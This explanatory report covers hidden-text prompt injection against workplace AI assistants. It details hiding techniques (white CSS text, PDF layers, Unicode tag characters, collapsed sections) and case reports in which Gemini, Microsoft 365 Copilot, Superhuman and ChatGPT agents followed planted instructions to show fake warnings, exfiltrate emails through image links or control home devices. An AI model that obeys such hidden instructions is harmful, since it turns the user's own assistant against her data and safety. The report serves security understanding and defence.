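# Hidden-text prompt injection in workplace software: email, documents, customer records, code review and recorded calls

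## What hidden-text injection is and who can carry it out

Hidden-text prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model to read other people's writing. The attacker puts instructions into an email, a document or some other workplace text and hides them from the people who handle it. The model still receives them and may act on them.

In an ordinary case, an employee asks the assistant in her mail program to summarise a long message. The message contains an instruction, invisible on her screen, to end the summary with a warning that her password has expired and a telephone number to call. The assistant complies, and she sees a competent summary followed by what looks like a notice from her company's software. She has not opened an attachment or clicked a link, and if she rereads the email, she finds nothing odd in it.

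An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as search, email or a database, and act on a user's behalf. The payload is the planted instruction, and the channel is the kind of workplace content that carries it, such as an email, a document or a field in a customer record.

### What the model receives

To produce the summary, the mail program joins three things in order into a single text: the standing instructions of the operator (the company that built the assistant), the employee's request, and the email, including any part she cannot see. The software splits this text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and the model predicts one token after another until the summary is complete. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

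Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many familiar security holes to the old mistake of mixing data with commands. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name, and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped that language models could also take instructions and data separately. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only ever predicts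 the next token, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Developers use markers in the text to separate the operator's instructions, the user's request and material that a tool has fetched. OpenAI trains its models to trust system instructions most, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output least. Under that ranking, a model can use an email's contents in a summary but should not follow instructions in the email. However, the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else, and a model has to learn to rely on them.

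Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on labels to identify the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained small classifiers, which they call role probes, on the models' internal activations. Since only the labels varied, the probes could learn only the labels' effect. The researchers then took 200 real conversations, relabelled the users' sentences as tool output and applied the probes. In all four models, wording had more effect than the label. The probes still gave the sentences a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

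In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the planted command worked 2% of the time in the group where the model registered it least as user text and 70% of the time in the group where the model registered it most. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Models do not obey everything they read. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, which followed them in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated a more trusted role, success rose to between 56 and 70% on all the models. They attribute this to training that teaches models to recognise familiar attacks but not to identify where a piece of text comes from. If they are right, a low failure rate on known attacks is little evidence that a model will resist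 new ones.

### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stopped translating a passage because the passage contained an instruction to do so. Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

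Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the attacker types the instructions into the prompt himself. These often do little damage. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Prompt injection* that it is not a major problem if a user tricks an application that shows its output only to that user. He saw the serious danger in assistants that read other people's messages and can act on what they read.

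Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Without interacting with the assistant directly, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will later read for someone else. The model then follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) still classifies textual attacks by whether they arrive through user input or external content.

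The team built mock applications on OpenAI models and also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. In one mock application, an email assistant read a message containing the attacker's instructions, looked through the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, whose own assistants could then pick up the same instructions. In the Bing test, text hidden from the visitor on a web page instructed the assistant to coax out the visitor's real name and offer a link that would send it to the attacker. The mock applications ran on prepared content and had no access to real systems, so they showed that the mechanism worked but not how often it would work in an office.

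Indirect injection involved hidden text from the start. In the same spring, Willison reported that Mark Riedl had added a line of white text on a white background to his academic profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing did. Hidden-text injection is indirect injection in which the text is hidden from people. The model receives the text whether or not it is hidden, but hiding it removes the chance that a reader notices it and objects.

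Many people use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but they are different attacks. A jailbreaker is a user who persuades a model to break its maker's rules, whereas in an indirect injection an attacker turns the user's own assistant against her. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own users at risk.

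### Who can write to what an agent reads

Security engineers have an older term, the confused deputy, for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV asking for an interview, and the recruiter's CV-scoring system treats it as an instruction. The applicant has no account on that system and didn't break into it. He only had to submit a CV, as the recruiter had invited him to do.

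In any channel, the potential attackers are those who can put text where an agent will read it. Greshake and colleagues described delivering attacks through email, files and code. For the other channels, who can attack follows from how the software ordinarily takes in text. Customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores leads, contacts and deals, often copies in what strangers type into a web form. Collapsed content is text hidden behind a toggle or an expand button.

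| Channel | Who can write to it | Who normally reads it | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The recipient | When the recipient asks for a summary, a reply or a search; on arrival, if software sorts or answers mail by itself |
| Document | Its authors and editors, including outsiders who send or share a file | Colleagues who open it | When a user asks about the file, or when a search across company files retrieves it |
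| Record field | Staff, and outsiders whose forms or messages feed the record | Sales and support staff | When someone asks for a briefing on a customer, or when the agent works through new entries |
| Code comment | Contributors, authors of imported packages and, on open projects, anyone who proposes a change | Programmers and reviewers | When the agent completes, explains or reviews code |
| Transcript | Anyone who speaks on the call, by way of the transcription software | Few people; sometimes a participant checking a point | When the agent writes minutes or draws up a list of tasks |
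| Collapsed block | Anyone who may edit or comment on the page around it | Only those who open it | When the agent takes in the whole page |

Email is the most exposed channel, since a stranger can send a message for free and without an invitation. Public code projects and web forms are nearly as exposed. An attacker who wants to plant instructions in an internal document or a meeting transcript generally needs to be an insider, a business partner or an invited guest, or has to get a file or a call accepted first. Hardly anyone reads a full transcript, and a collapsed block stays hidden until someone opens it, so an attacker may not need special formatting to hide text in either.

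An attacker who can place text in a channel will not always succeed. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in code comments to influence a code-completion assistant. The attack worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger applications, because the assistant selects which snippets the model receives.

An agent with long-term memory can store a planted instruction and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual to see at either moment, according to Chu's (2026) survey of 116 papers, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, misplaced trust in a source.

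### The lethal trifecta

What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can reach. Willison named three capabilities that together allow the theft of data, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

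Security people call that last step exfiltration. A mail assistant that can send replies has all three capabilities, because it reads a private mailbox, strangers can write to that mailbox, and its replies can carry information outside the organization. In other products, the combination arises when a user connects separate tools that are each harmless alone. The third capability also covers more than sending messages. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either address can contain stolen text.

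According to Willison, vendors have promptly fixed almost all the reported attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the route the attacker used to get data out. This is sensible but only a partial fix, because the model is still as likely as before to follow planted instructions.

Such an assistant can still mislead its user. The false password warning at the beginning needed no access to private data and no outgoing connection, because the employee herself would make the call and read out whatever she was asked for. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results, and pointed out that an attacker could make an assistant misreport other people's emails or leave some out. An employee who relies on summaries because she has no time to read the originals would find it hard to notice.

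In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such steering can affect a user's decision. In their experiments, an assistant running on GPT-5 helped a user choose among three options, and the attacker could write only the material attached to one of them. The attacker could not see the user's private information and never received any of it, and could not change the facts about any option or give the assistant new permissions. The attacker's instructions told the assistant to keep that option prominent, connect it with whatever it knew about the user and offer help with the next steps. Compared with neutral material, these instructions raised the share of cases in which the user chose the attacker's option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments.

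The users in that study were six language models, and the options were invented. The attacker's option also always met the user's core requirements. People might be harder or easier to steer, and the size of the effect in a real office is unknown. Still, the trifecta is a test for data theft, and an assistant that passes it can do other kinds of damage.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

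A case report by security researchers usually describes a proof of concept, a demonstration without real victims. It can show whether and how someone could make a particular product misbehave at a particular time, but not how often such attacks happen. The vendor may have fixed the flaw before the report came out.

Controlled experiments measure, under fixed conditions, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the payload asks. They can also isolate the effect of factors such as the model, the wording or the placement of the hidden text. Estimates of how much planted text is in circulation come from telemetry, the data that security and software companies collect from the traffic they handle, and from scans of the public web. Finding a payload in these sources does not prove that any model followed it.

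Confirmed uses, such as those in court filings or job applications, show who uses hidden instructions outside the laboratory and why. Tests of defences measure how much a protection lowers the attack's success rate, how much it reduces the system's useful work, and whether it still works when the attacker knows about it and adapts.

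## How text stays out of a reader's sight and still reaches the model

Work email is usually sent as HTML, the markup language of web pages. Suppose one such email contains two sentences about a budget meeting. One, in black type, gives the date as Tuesday 12 May. The other, which the sender has coloured white to match the background, gives it as Thursday 14 May. Neither sentence tells a model to do anything, and the worst likely outcome is that someone turns up on the wrong day.

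The mail server stores the message as one long string of characters, which contains both sentences, tags that mark the paragraphs, and style rules that set the colours. When the recipient opens the message, her mail program renders it, turning the stored content into what she sees on the screen. The program applies the colour rule, and she reads that the meeting is on Tuesday. When she asks her assistant for the date, different software extracts text for the model from the same stored content. Most extraction software collects words and ignores how they look, so the model may receive both dates.

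Strictly defined, hidden text is text that the extraction software passes to the model but the reader's program does not show. Whether a sentence is hidden therefore depends on both programs as well as on the sender. A colleague whose mail program discards colours will see both dates, and an assistant whose extraction software drops the white sentence will receive only one date.

### One email through three extractors

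The simplest extractor passes the HTML to the model unchanged. The model receives both dates and the rule that colours the Thursday date white, so in principle it could infer that the recipient cannot see that date.

Many developers strip the tags first, because markup uses tokens and adds little to a summary. A tag stripper also passes on both dates, but it removes the colour rule, which is the only evidence of which date the recipient can see. The model then receives two plain sentences that contradict each other.

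Optical character recognition (OCR) instead reads the text from an image of the rendered email. The Thursday date does not appear in that image, so the model receives only Tuesday. Microsoft's Defender mail filter can use this method to analyse a message's visible text.

However, OCR software can read some text that people can't see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts in documents, reports that the free OCR program Tesseract could read near-white text on a white page when the two shades differed by only one step out of 255 in each colour, which nobody would notice. An attacker who knows that a system uses OCR can hide text this way.

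The result also depends on how the sender hides the line. The table shows what would normally happen to the Thursday date.

| How the sender hides the date | Raw HTML | Tags stripped | OCR of the rendered email |
|---|---|---|---|
| White type on white | Passes it on | Passes it on | Drops it, unless the shades differ slightly |
| Zero-size or off-screen text | Passes it on | Passes it on | Drops it |
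| A style rule that switches the text off | Passes it on | Passes it on, unless the software checks the styling | Drops it |
| A comment in the HTML code | Passes it on | Usually drops it | Drops it |
| A value inside a tag | Passes it on | Usually drops it | Drops it |
| A closed collapsible section | Passes it on | Passes it on | Drops it, unless the software opens the section first |

### HTML and CSS

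Designers control the look of an HTML page with CSS, a language of style rules. Almost every rule that changes how text looks can also make it invisible, but the text stays in the file.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found most of the known methods in use on live web pages. Some pages set the type size to zero, or shrink the box around the text to zero height and cut off whatever spills over. Others push the text thousands of pixels off the screen, make it fully transparent or match its colour to the background. The CSS rule display:none removes the text from the layout, while visibility:hidden hides the text but leaves its space empty. Murray adds two more methods, laying an image over the text and clipping the visible area to nothing.

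A single page can combine many of these methods. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden messages for any AI system that vets advertisements. One page contained 24 injection attempts, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. The repetition makes sense if the attacker doesn't know which extractor the target uses, since only one copy has to reach the model. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking system in real use.

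HTML files also contain text that browsers never display, whatever the style rules are. This can include programmers' comments, information in the page header meant for search engines, and attributes, which are named values inside tags, such as an image's description. Unit 42 found planted instructions in attributes and in the code of image files embedded in a page. A model that receives the raw HTML receives all of this text. A tag stripper usually deletes it, although many deliberately keep image descriptions.

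Planted text can also be stored in encoded form. When someone opens the page, a script decodes the text and inserts it out of sight, sometimes after a delay. Scanners and extractors that read only the stored file miss the text, as do scanners that check the page too early, but an agent using a real browser can pick it up. Mail programs generally don't run scripts, so this method matters more for agents that browse the web than for those that read email.

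Unit 42 also found a script that drew hidden text as an image, which some tools that use OCR can read but software that collects only the page's text cannot. A company that switches from tag stripping to OCR therefore blocks most of the methods above but becomes exposed to a smaller number of others.

### Word-processor files and PDFs

White or tiny type hides text in a word processor as it does on a web page. Microsoft Word also has a font setting called Hidden, which removes the selected words from the page but keeps them in the file. If a company's software converts Word files to PDF before extracting the text, text marked Hidden is normally lost, but white text remains.

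A PDF file is a list of drawing instructions, which tell the viewing program to place certain characters at a certain position, in a certain font and colour. Nothing obliges the author to choose a position on the page or a colour that anyone can see. Murray lists the possibilities:

- text in the colour of the page, fully transparent text, or text too small to read;
- text underneath an image;
- text outside the page's boundaries;
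- text on a layer that the author has switched off;
- text in a drawing mode that neither fills in nor outlines the letters, so that a reader can select and copy them but not see them.

He also describes a method from Xiong and colleagues, who tampered with the font. A font maps each character code to a shape, and a doctored font can map the code for one letter to the shape of another, or to a blank. The reader sees the shapes, but an extractor collects the codes. Murray tried this with a font in which every shape was blank.

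Invisible text in a PDF often has a legitimate purpose. Schlegel discusses it in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* as a judge who reads court filings and says he is no expert in AI security. A scanned filing is an image of a page, so scanning software makes it searchable by recognising the words and placing them behind the image as a text layer. The judge sees the image, while the computer reads the text layer. In an honest scan the two match, apart from recognition errors, but the PDF format does not require them to.

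Programs that extract text from PDFs also differ in what they include. Murray found that pdftotext, a widely used free program, skips text in layers that are switched off and text that lies wholly outside the page area. ChatGPT extracted both kinds of text from files he gave it in August 2025, though his evidence is a single saved conversation and does not establish how the product behaves now. A company might therefore check incoming files with one program, find no hidden text, and then give them to an assistant that uses a different program and receives it.

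### Invisible Unicode characters

All the methods so far rely on formatting, which plain text database fields, lines of code and calendar entry titles don't have. In these places, an attacker can use characters that are themselves invisible.

The Unicode standard gives every character in every script a number, written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal code. The capital letter A is U+0041. The standard's tag block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains a second copy of the ordinary keyboard characters, as Microsoft explains. Each copy's number is higher than the original's by the same amount, so the copy of A is U+E0041. The block was meant for labelling the language of a text, but that use has largely died out. Most fonts and programs display nothing for these characters.

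The flag of Wales is a harmless example. It appears as one emoji but is stored as seven characters. The first is a plain black flag, U+1F3F4. The next five are tag characters that spell "gbwls", for Great Britain and Wales, and the last is a tag character that marks the end. A phone that supports the sequence shows the Welsh flag in place of the black one. The flags of England and Scotland work the same way.

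A sender could write the Thursday date in tag characters in the middle of the visible sentence about Tuesday. The date would reach the model whether the software passes on raw HTML or strips the HTML tags first, because both methods treat tag characters like any other characters. OCR would miss it. The hidden date would also survive copying and pasting, since it is part of the text and doesn't depend on a style rule. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, after the old standard for keyboard characters.

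Tag characters can carry instructions only if the model can interpret them. Microsoft says that an assistant that takes in the raw text can decode them and may follow what they spell. Deleting tag characters before the text reaches the model prevents this, but implementations vary.

Other invisible characters carry no message. A zero-width space or a soft hyphen placed inside a word leaves its appearance unchanged but breaks it up for a filter that searches for the exact word. In 2026, Microsoft found a phishing campaign that used tag characters to split words such as "funding" in this way. The campaign included no instructions for an AI system. A control character for right-to-left scripts reverses the order in which letters appear on the screen, so a reader sees gibberish while the stored text is a normal sentence. Unit 42 found this character on the same scam page, along with Cyrillic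 letters that look just like Latin ones.

### Collapsed content

The HTML details element holds text that a reader can open and close. The page shows a short title with a small triangle beside it, and clicking the title reveals the rest. The folded text is in the page as ordinary text before anyone clicks, so both the raw HTML and the stripped version include it.

Workplace programs also let writers fold text out of view. Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, does this with a toggle, and Confluence, Atlassian's program for internal company wikis, does it with the expand macro. Whether an agent receives the folded text depends on how it gets the page, which the two companies' documentation partly covers.

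Notion stores a page as a list of blocks, and the text inside a toggle is stored in child blocks. A request for a page's contents returns only the top level. According to Notion's *Working with page content*, the response marks every block that has children, and a developer who wants the complete page has to request those children separately, level by level. A developer might skip this step, and the agent would then miss the text inside the toggle and all other nested content.

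Notion also has a newer method that returns the whole page at once in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. Notion's *Retrieve page markdown* recommends this method especially for agents. In the older version of the notation, Notion's reference shows a toggle as a details element containing the title followed by the folded text, so an agent can read that text without opening the toggle. A page with more than roughly 20,000 blocks may arrive incomplete.

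A person may also see things on a Notion page that the model never receives, because Notion's Markdown does not yet include bookmarks, embedded content or link previews.

Notion's *Export your content* covers PDF, HTML and Markdown exports but doesn't specify whether a closed toggle is expanded in the exported file. It does mention that an HTML export can include comments, even resolved ones.

In Confluence, the expand macro is collapsed by default, which hides the text inside it. Atlassian's *Expand Macro*, written for the version that companies run on their own servers, says that readers must click each macro separately to open it. In Atlassian's example of a page's stored markup, the hidden sentence is a normal paragraph between the tags that mark the start and end of the macro. Software can also request this markup, and Atlassian's *Find the page storage format in Confluence Cloud as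 a non-admin* explains how people without administrator rights can do so. An agent that reads the markup gets the hidden text along with the rest of the page.

In its server documentation and in *Insert the expand macro*, which covers the cloud version, Atlassian states that the macro opens automatically in PDF and HTML exports. Users have reported varying results. Knaus (2021), in *Export to PDF with both Expanded and Collapsed Expand Macros*, wanted to send an outside partner only the current week's notes and had collapsed the sections for earlier weeks, but they all appeared in the PDF. Another user, Smith, reported the same year that the collapsed text was missing from a PDF but present in a Word file. Pangilinan (2025), in *Export to Word does not export content of expand macro*, found the collapsed text in neither format.

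Nobody appears to have checked these forum posts, and the users may have had different versions or settings. The documentation is a better source on what Confluence is supposed to do. But a company that feeds exported pages to an agent can't tell from the documentation alone whether they contain the folded text, and would have to open a few files to check.

### Unseen, folded and unread text

These techniques differ in how well they hide text from an attentive reader. She cannot see text such as white type or tag characters. Folded text appears if she clicks to expand it. Some text is in plain view but nobody reads it, like the last lines of a long notes field or the fortieth minute of a meeting transcript.

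Text that people can see but rarely read is not hidden by the strict definition, but it can serve an attacker the same way. Unit 42 found a site imitating a betting company that had its message to AI systems in the page footer, in ordinary type, where few visitors look. White type in a contract is hard to explain innocently, and a program can find it by comparing the rendered page with the extracted text. That comparison would miss the footer message because it appears in both versions.

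Text in an email can escape a reader's notice in three ways. HTML messages can contain invisible text, many mail programs collapse the earlier messages in a conversation, and few people reread a long thread to the bottom. PDF and Word files can also contain invisible text, and a long appendix will often go unread. Wiki pages are well suited to collapsed text.

Customer records are mostly plain-text fields, so an attacker who writes into one usually has to rely on nobody reading it, unless the software accepts invisible tag characters. Comments in program code are also visible to anyone who opens the file. But code-hosting sites commonly let programmers describe proposed changes in Markdown with some HTML, including comments that don't show on the page and sections that can be collapsed.

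Almost all of a call transcript goes unread. A speaker can't hide an instruction by changing the type size or colour, but an hour of talk at 150 words a minute produces about 9,000 words, enough for one sentence to go unnoticed. Notion's meeting notes put a summary, a list of action points and the full transcript on the same page. Its Markdown method leaves the transcript out unless the developer asks for it. Notion's *Working with markdown content* explains that the newer version of the notation replaces the transcript with a placeholder that includes directions for loading the full text. An agent that follows those directions will read far more of the transcript than most attendees do.

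### Legitimate hidden text

Most hidden text is harmless, and much of it is useful. Companies often start a newsletter with a short line that appears next to the subject in the inbox, and hide it in the opened email with the same style rules an attacker would use. Websites hide labels that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors. A button that shows only a magnifying glass, for example, may have the word "Search" placed off-screen. Designers avoid display:none for these labels because screen readers also skip text hidden that way. Many pages also contain two versions of a menu, one for phones and one for desktop computers, and hide the one they don't need.

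When Microsoft began searching email for tag characters, its first rule flagged every message that contained one, including those with flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still benign. Some were residue from email security systems and mailbox providers, and others came from researchers testing the technique.

Folded text also has legitimate uses. Atlassian recommends the expand macro for keeping obsolete information on a page for future reference. If a page keeps an old procedure this way, a person who leaves the section closed reads only the current one, but an agent receives both and may answer from the old one even without an attack.

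A filter that blocked all hidden text would therefore stop newsletters, scanned contracts and accessible websites. Murray's detector avoids most of these false alarms by flagging hidden text only if it resembles an instruction to a model. But it would probably miss the email about the budget meeting, because the white sentence gives only a date, in the same words an honest sender would use.

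## Case reports: email and calendar assistants

A vulnerability disclosure is a report of a security flaw in a product, usually published after the finder has warned the maker in private. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such warnings. The finder sends the maker a description of the attack, often with a video, and agrees to wait before publishing so that the maker can fix the flaw. A serious flaw may also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of such flaws, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

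For ordinary software, a CVE record normally lists the versions that have the flaw, so a sceptic can install one and try the attack. This rarely works for AI assistants, because they run on the maker's servers and the maker can change them at any time. For example, the GCVE vulnerability database's record for a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot has only a dash in the version field.

A disclosure shows that an attack worked at least once, but it often leaves out how many attempts that took. In 2026, the security company Adversa published an attack on the chatbot Grok without giving a success rate, so readers couldn't tell whether it worked reliably or rarely. When The Hacker News (2026) asked, Adversa said it had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded in 40% of attempts. Eight successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 20 and 60%.

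Researchers have little reason to write up an assistant that ignored their planted email, so published disclosures don't show how vulnerable the average product is. They also normally test on their own accounts, so their reports can't show whether anyone was harmed. Vendors often add that they know of no real attacks, but the reliability of that claim depends on what their logs record and how thoroughly they looked.

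### A false warning in Gmail summaries

On 10 July 2025, 0din disclosed a flaw in Gemini for Workspace, the assistant Google builds into Gmail and its office programs. An outside researcher had submitted the flaw to 0din, which TechSpot describes as Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a test email whose body contained an instruction in white type of size zero, which Gmail displayed as blank space. The email had no links or attachments for a spam filter to flag. When the recipient opened it and clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini wrote the summary and then followed the hidden instruction, adding what looked like a notice from Google. The notice warned that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password and gave a telephone number to call.

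Figueroa attributes the success partly to wording that made the instruction look as if it came from an administrator. This is plausible, because planted text worked far better in Ye and colleagues' experiments when it imitated a trusted role. But he reports no comparison with the same instruction in plain wording, and no success rate. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes how its journalist independently reproduced the flaw and got Gemini to include links to active phishing sites. Forcepoint researchers have also altered email summaries with hidden HTML in a laboratory, according to ReversingLabs.

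Google replied that it had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited*, which relies on reporting by Bleeping Computer, a Google spokesperson said some defences were still being rolled out to users. A few days after the disclosure, Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links.

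That probably stopped the email in the report, but it is less clear whether it would stop one worded differently. Figueroa notes that researchers first reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that Google had already published countermeasures, yet the technique still worked a year later.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

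The planted email worked even though Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, two academics who did not discover the flaw, lists several defences the email had to get past, including a Microsoft classifier that looks for planted instructions and a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers.

When someone asks Copilot a question, it searches the mailbox for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model receives, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The planted email has no effect until a search retrieves it. According to Techworm, Aim found that attackers could improve their chances by sending a long email, or several, with passages that matched questions employees were likely to ask.

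Once the email was in Copilot's context, Copilot followed the instructions in it, collected sensitive data and sent it to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls this an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the earlier attack, the user sends the stolen data to the attacker by clicking a link whose address contains it, but EchoLeak required no click.

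This is why the reports call it a zero-click attack, one that needs no click or approval from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Somebody still had to ask Copilot a question, although some of the coverage described theft without any user interaction. The attacker could also take only what was in Copilot's context, meaning the text the model had received for that conversation. At a company that pays for Copilot, the need for a question offers little protection. The limit to Copilot's context matters more, because one email would not have given the attacker the company's whole archive.

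Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, and Aim published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a stronger claim from Microsoft, that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and about four months passed between Aim's warning and the fix.

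Radware found a similar problem in Deep Research, an agent within ChatGPT. In an attack Radware called Shadow Leak, an email caused the agent to extract data from a user's Gmail inbox. Dataconomy's *Radware tricks ChatGPT's Deep Research into Gmail data leak* (2025) reports that the whole attack ran on OpenAI's servers, where the usual security software could not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware reported it in June 2025.

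### Superhuman

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in AI assistant. After Grammarly bought the company, the security firm PromptArmor examined its products and published the results in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* in January 2026.

The planted email used white text on a white background, but PromptArmor points out that the attack would have worked just as well in ordinary black text. The user didn't have to open the email. They only had to ask the assistant to summarise recent mail, which is one of the most common requests people make of these programs.

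The assistant searched for messages from the last hour and found the planted one along with several private ones. The planted instructions presented the next step as a feedback form about the search results. The assistant followed them, writing the contents of the private emails into a web address and adding that address to its answer as the location of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, its request delivered the emails to the attacker.

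Superhuman's web page restricted which sites the browser could contact, which should have prevented this by blocking requests to a stranger's server. But the list of allowed sites included Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read what people submit. The attacker's address pointed to such a form. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) identifies the exception for Google's site as the root cause.

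In its tests, PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer, and in another case parts of more than 40 emails. The messages included financial, legal and medical information. PromptArmor also found a second way to extract emails, so a fix for Google Forms alone would have left them exposed. The assistant could open any address when it looked things up on the web, so planted instructions could make it open one that contained the stolen text.

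Another of the company's products, Superhuman Go, had a related flaw. It reads the web page the user is looking at and can search connected services such as Gmail. PromptArmor put instructions on a review site and had the user ask whether anything in her email would help her answer the bad reviews. The assistant found an email with quarterly financial figures and leaked them through a one-pixel-wide image. Grammarly's assistant could also leak data through images, but it seemed to read only the open document, so it seldom had access to a stranger's text and private data at the same time.

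PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman acknowledged the report the same day, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. It released further fixes on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported more findings, on 11 January. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' software, so it benefits from alarming discoveries, but it warmly praises Superhuman's response. Willison also credits Superhuman with treating the report as urgent.

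PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes an attack that sends data out the same way as in the Superhuman case. A user asks OpenAI's Codex to sort through her email, and Codex produces an image that submits her messages to an attacker's Google form. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026, more than three months after publishing the Superhuman case, and OpenAI has fixed it.

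### Calendar invitations to Gemini

In August 2025, three researchers in Israel published attacks in which an assistant acted in the physical world. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google Assistant and the web and phone versions of Gemini. They mostly sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, but in some tests they put the instructions in an email's subject line. They used only their own accounts.

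Google Calendar can hide an event title that contains injected instructions. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that the calendar shows only the five most recent events and hides the rest under "Show more". An attacker who sends six invitations can put the instructions in the title of the sixth, and Gemini will still read them.

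The user asked Gemini what was on her calendar, got an answer and said thank you. Gemini then switched on the boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights in the apartment. The attack used this delay because of how Google had built the assistant. One main model talked to the user and gave work to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and home devices. An agent could not start another agent, and its working text stayed private. Google intended these rules to contain an attack, but the calendar agent had to report event titles to the main model, which could start every other agent. The planted title contained an instruction for the main model to wait for an ordinary remark from the user, such as thanks, before acting.

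On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers used this to start Zoom and stream video of the user, and to open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. In another test, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The researchers also had it delete a random calendar event.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers didn't carry out all of them anew. One, planting disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, comes from earlier work by another researcher, and an email worm that would spread through the victim's contacts appears only as a possible extension of the data theft. The researchers rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse, and most of the attacks as "very likely". The likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs, the preparation time and how much the victim has to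 do. None of the six measures how often Gemini followed the planted instructions, so "very likely" means that an attack is easy to try and needs few resources. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack, notes that a question about the calendar may activate the planted text but isn't guaranteed to.

The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Users can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people never change the default, and that a spouse, boss or former friend would count as a known sender anyway. They call their method a "half-click" attack because the victim has to ask about her schedule, though people do so several times a day. The labels exaggerate the difference between this attack and those on EchoLeak and Superhuman, which also required the user to ask a question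 but were reported as zero-click.

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google describes the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them in Google's own products. Google says it now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, handles suspicious links more strictly and uses a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and found that the defences held.

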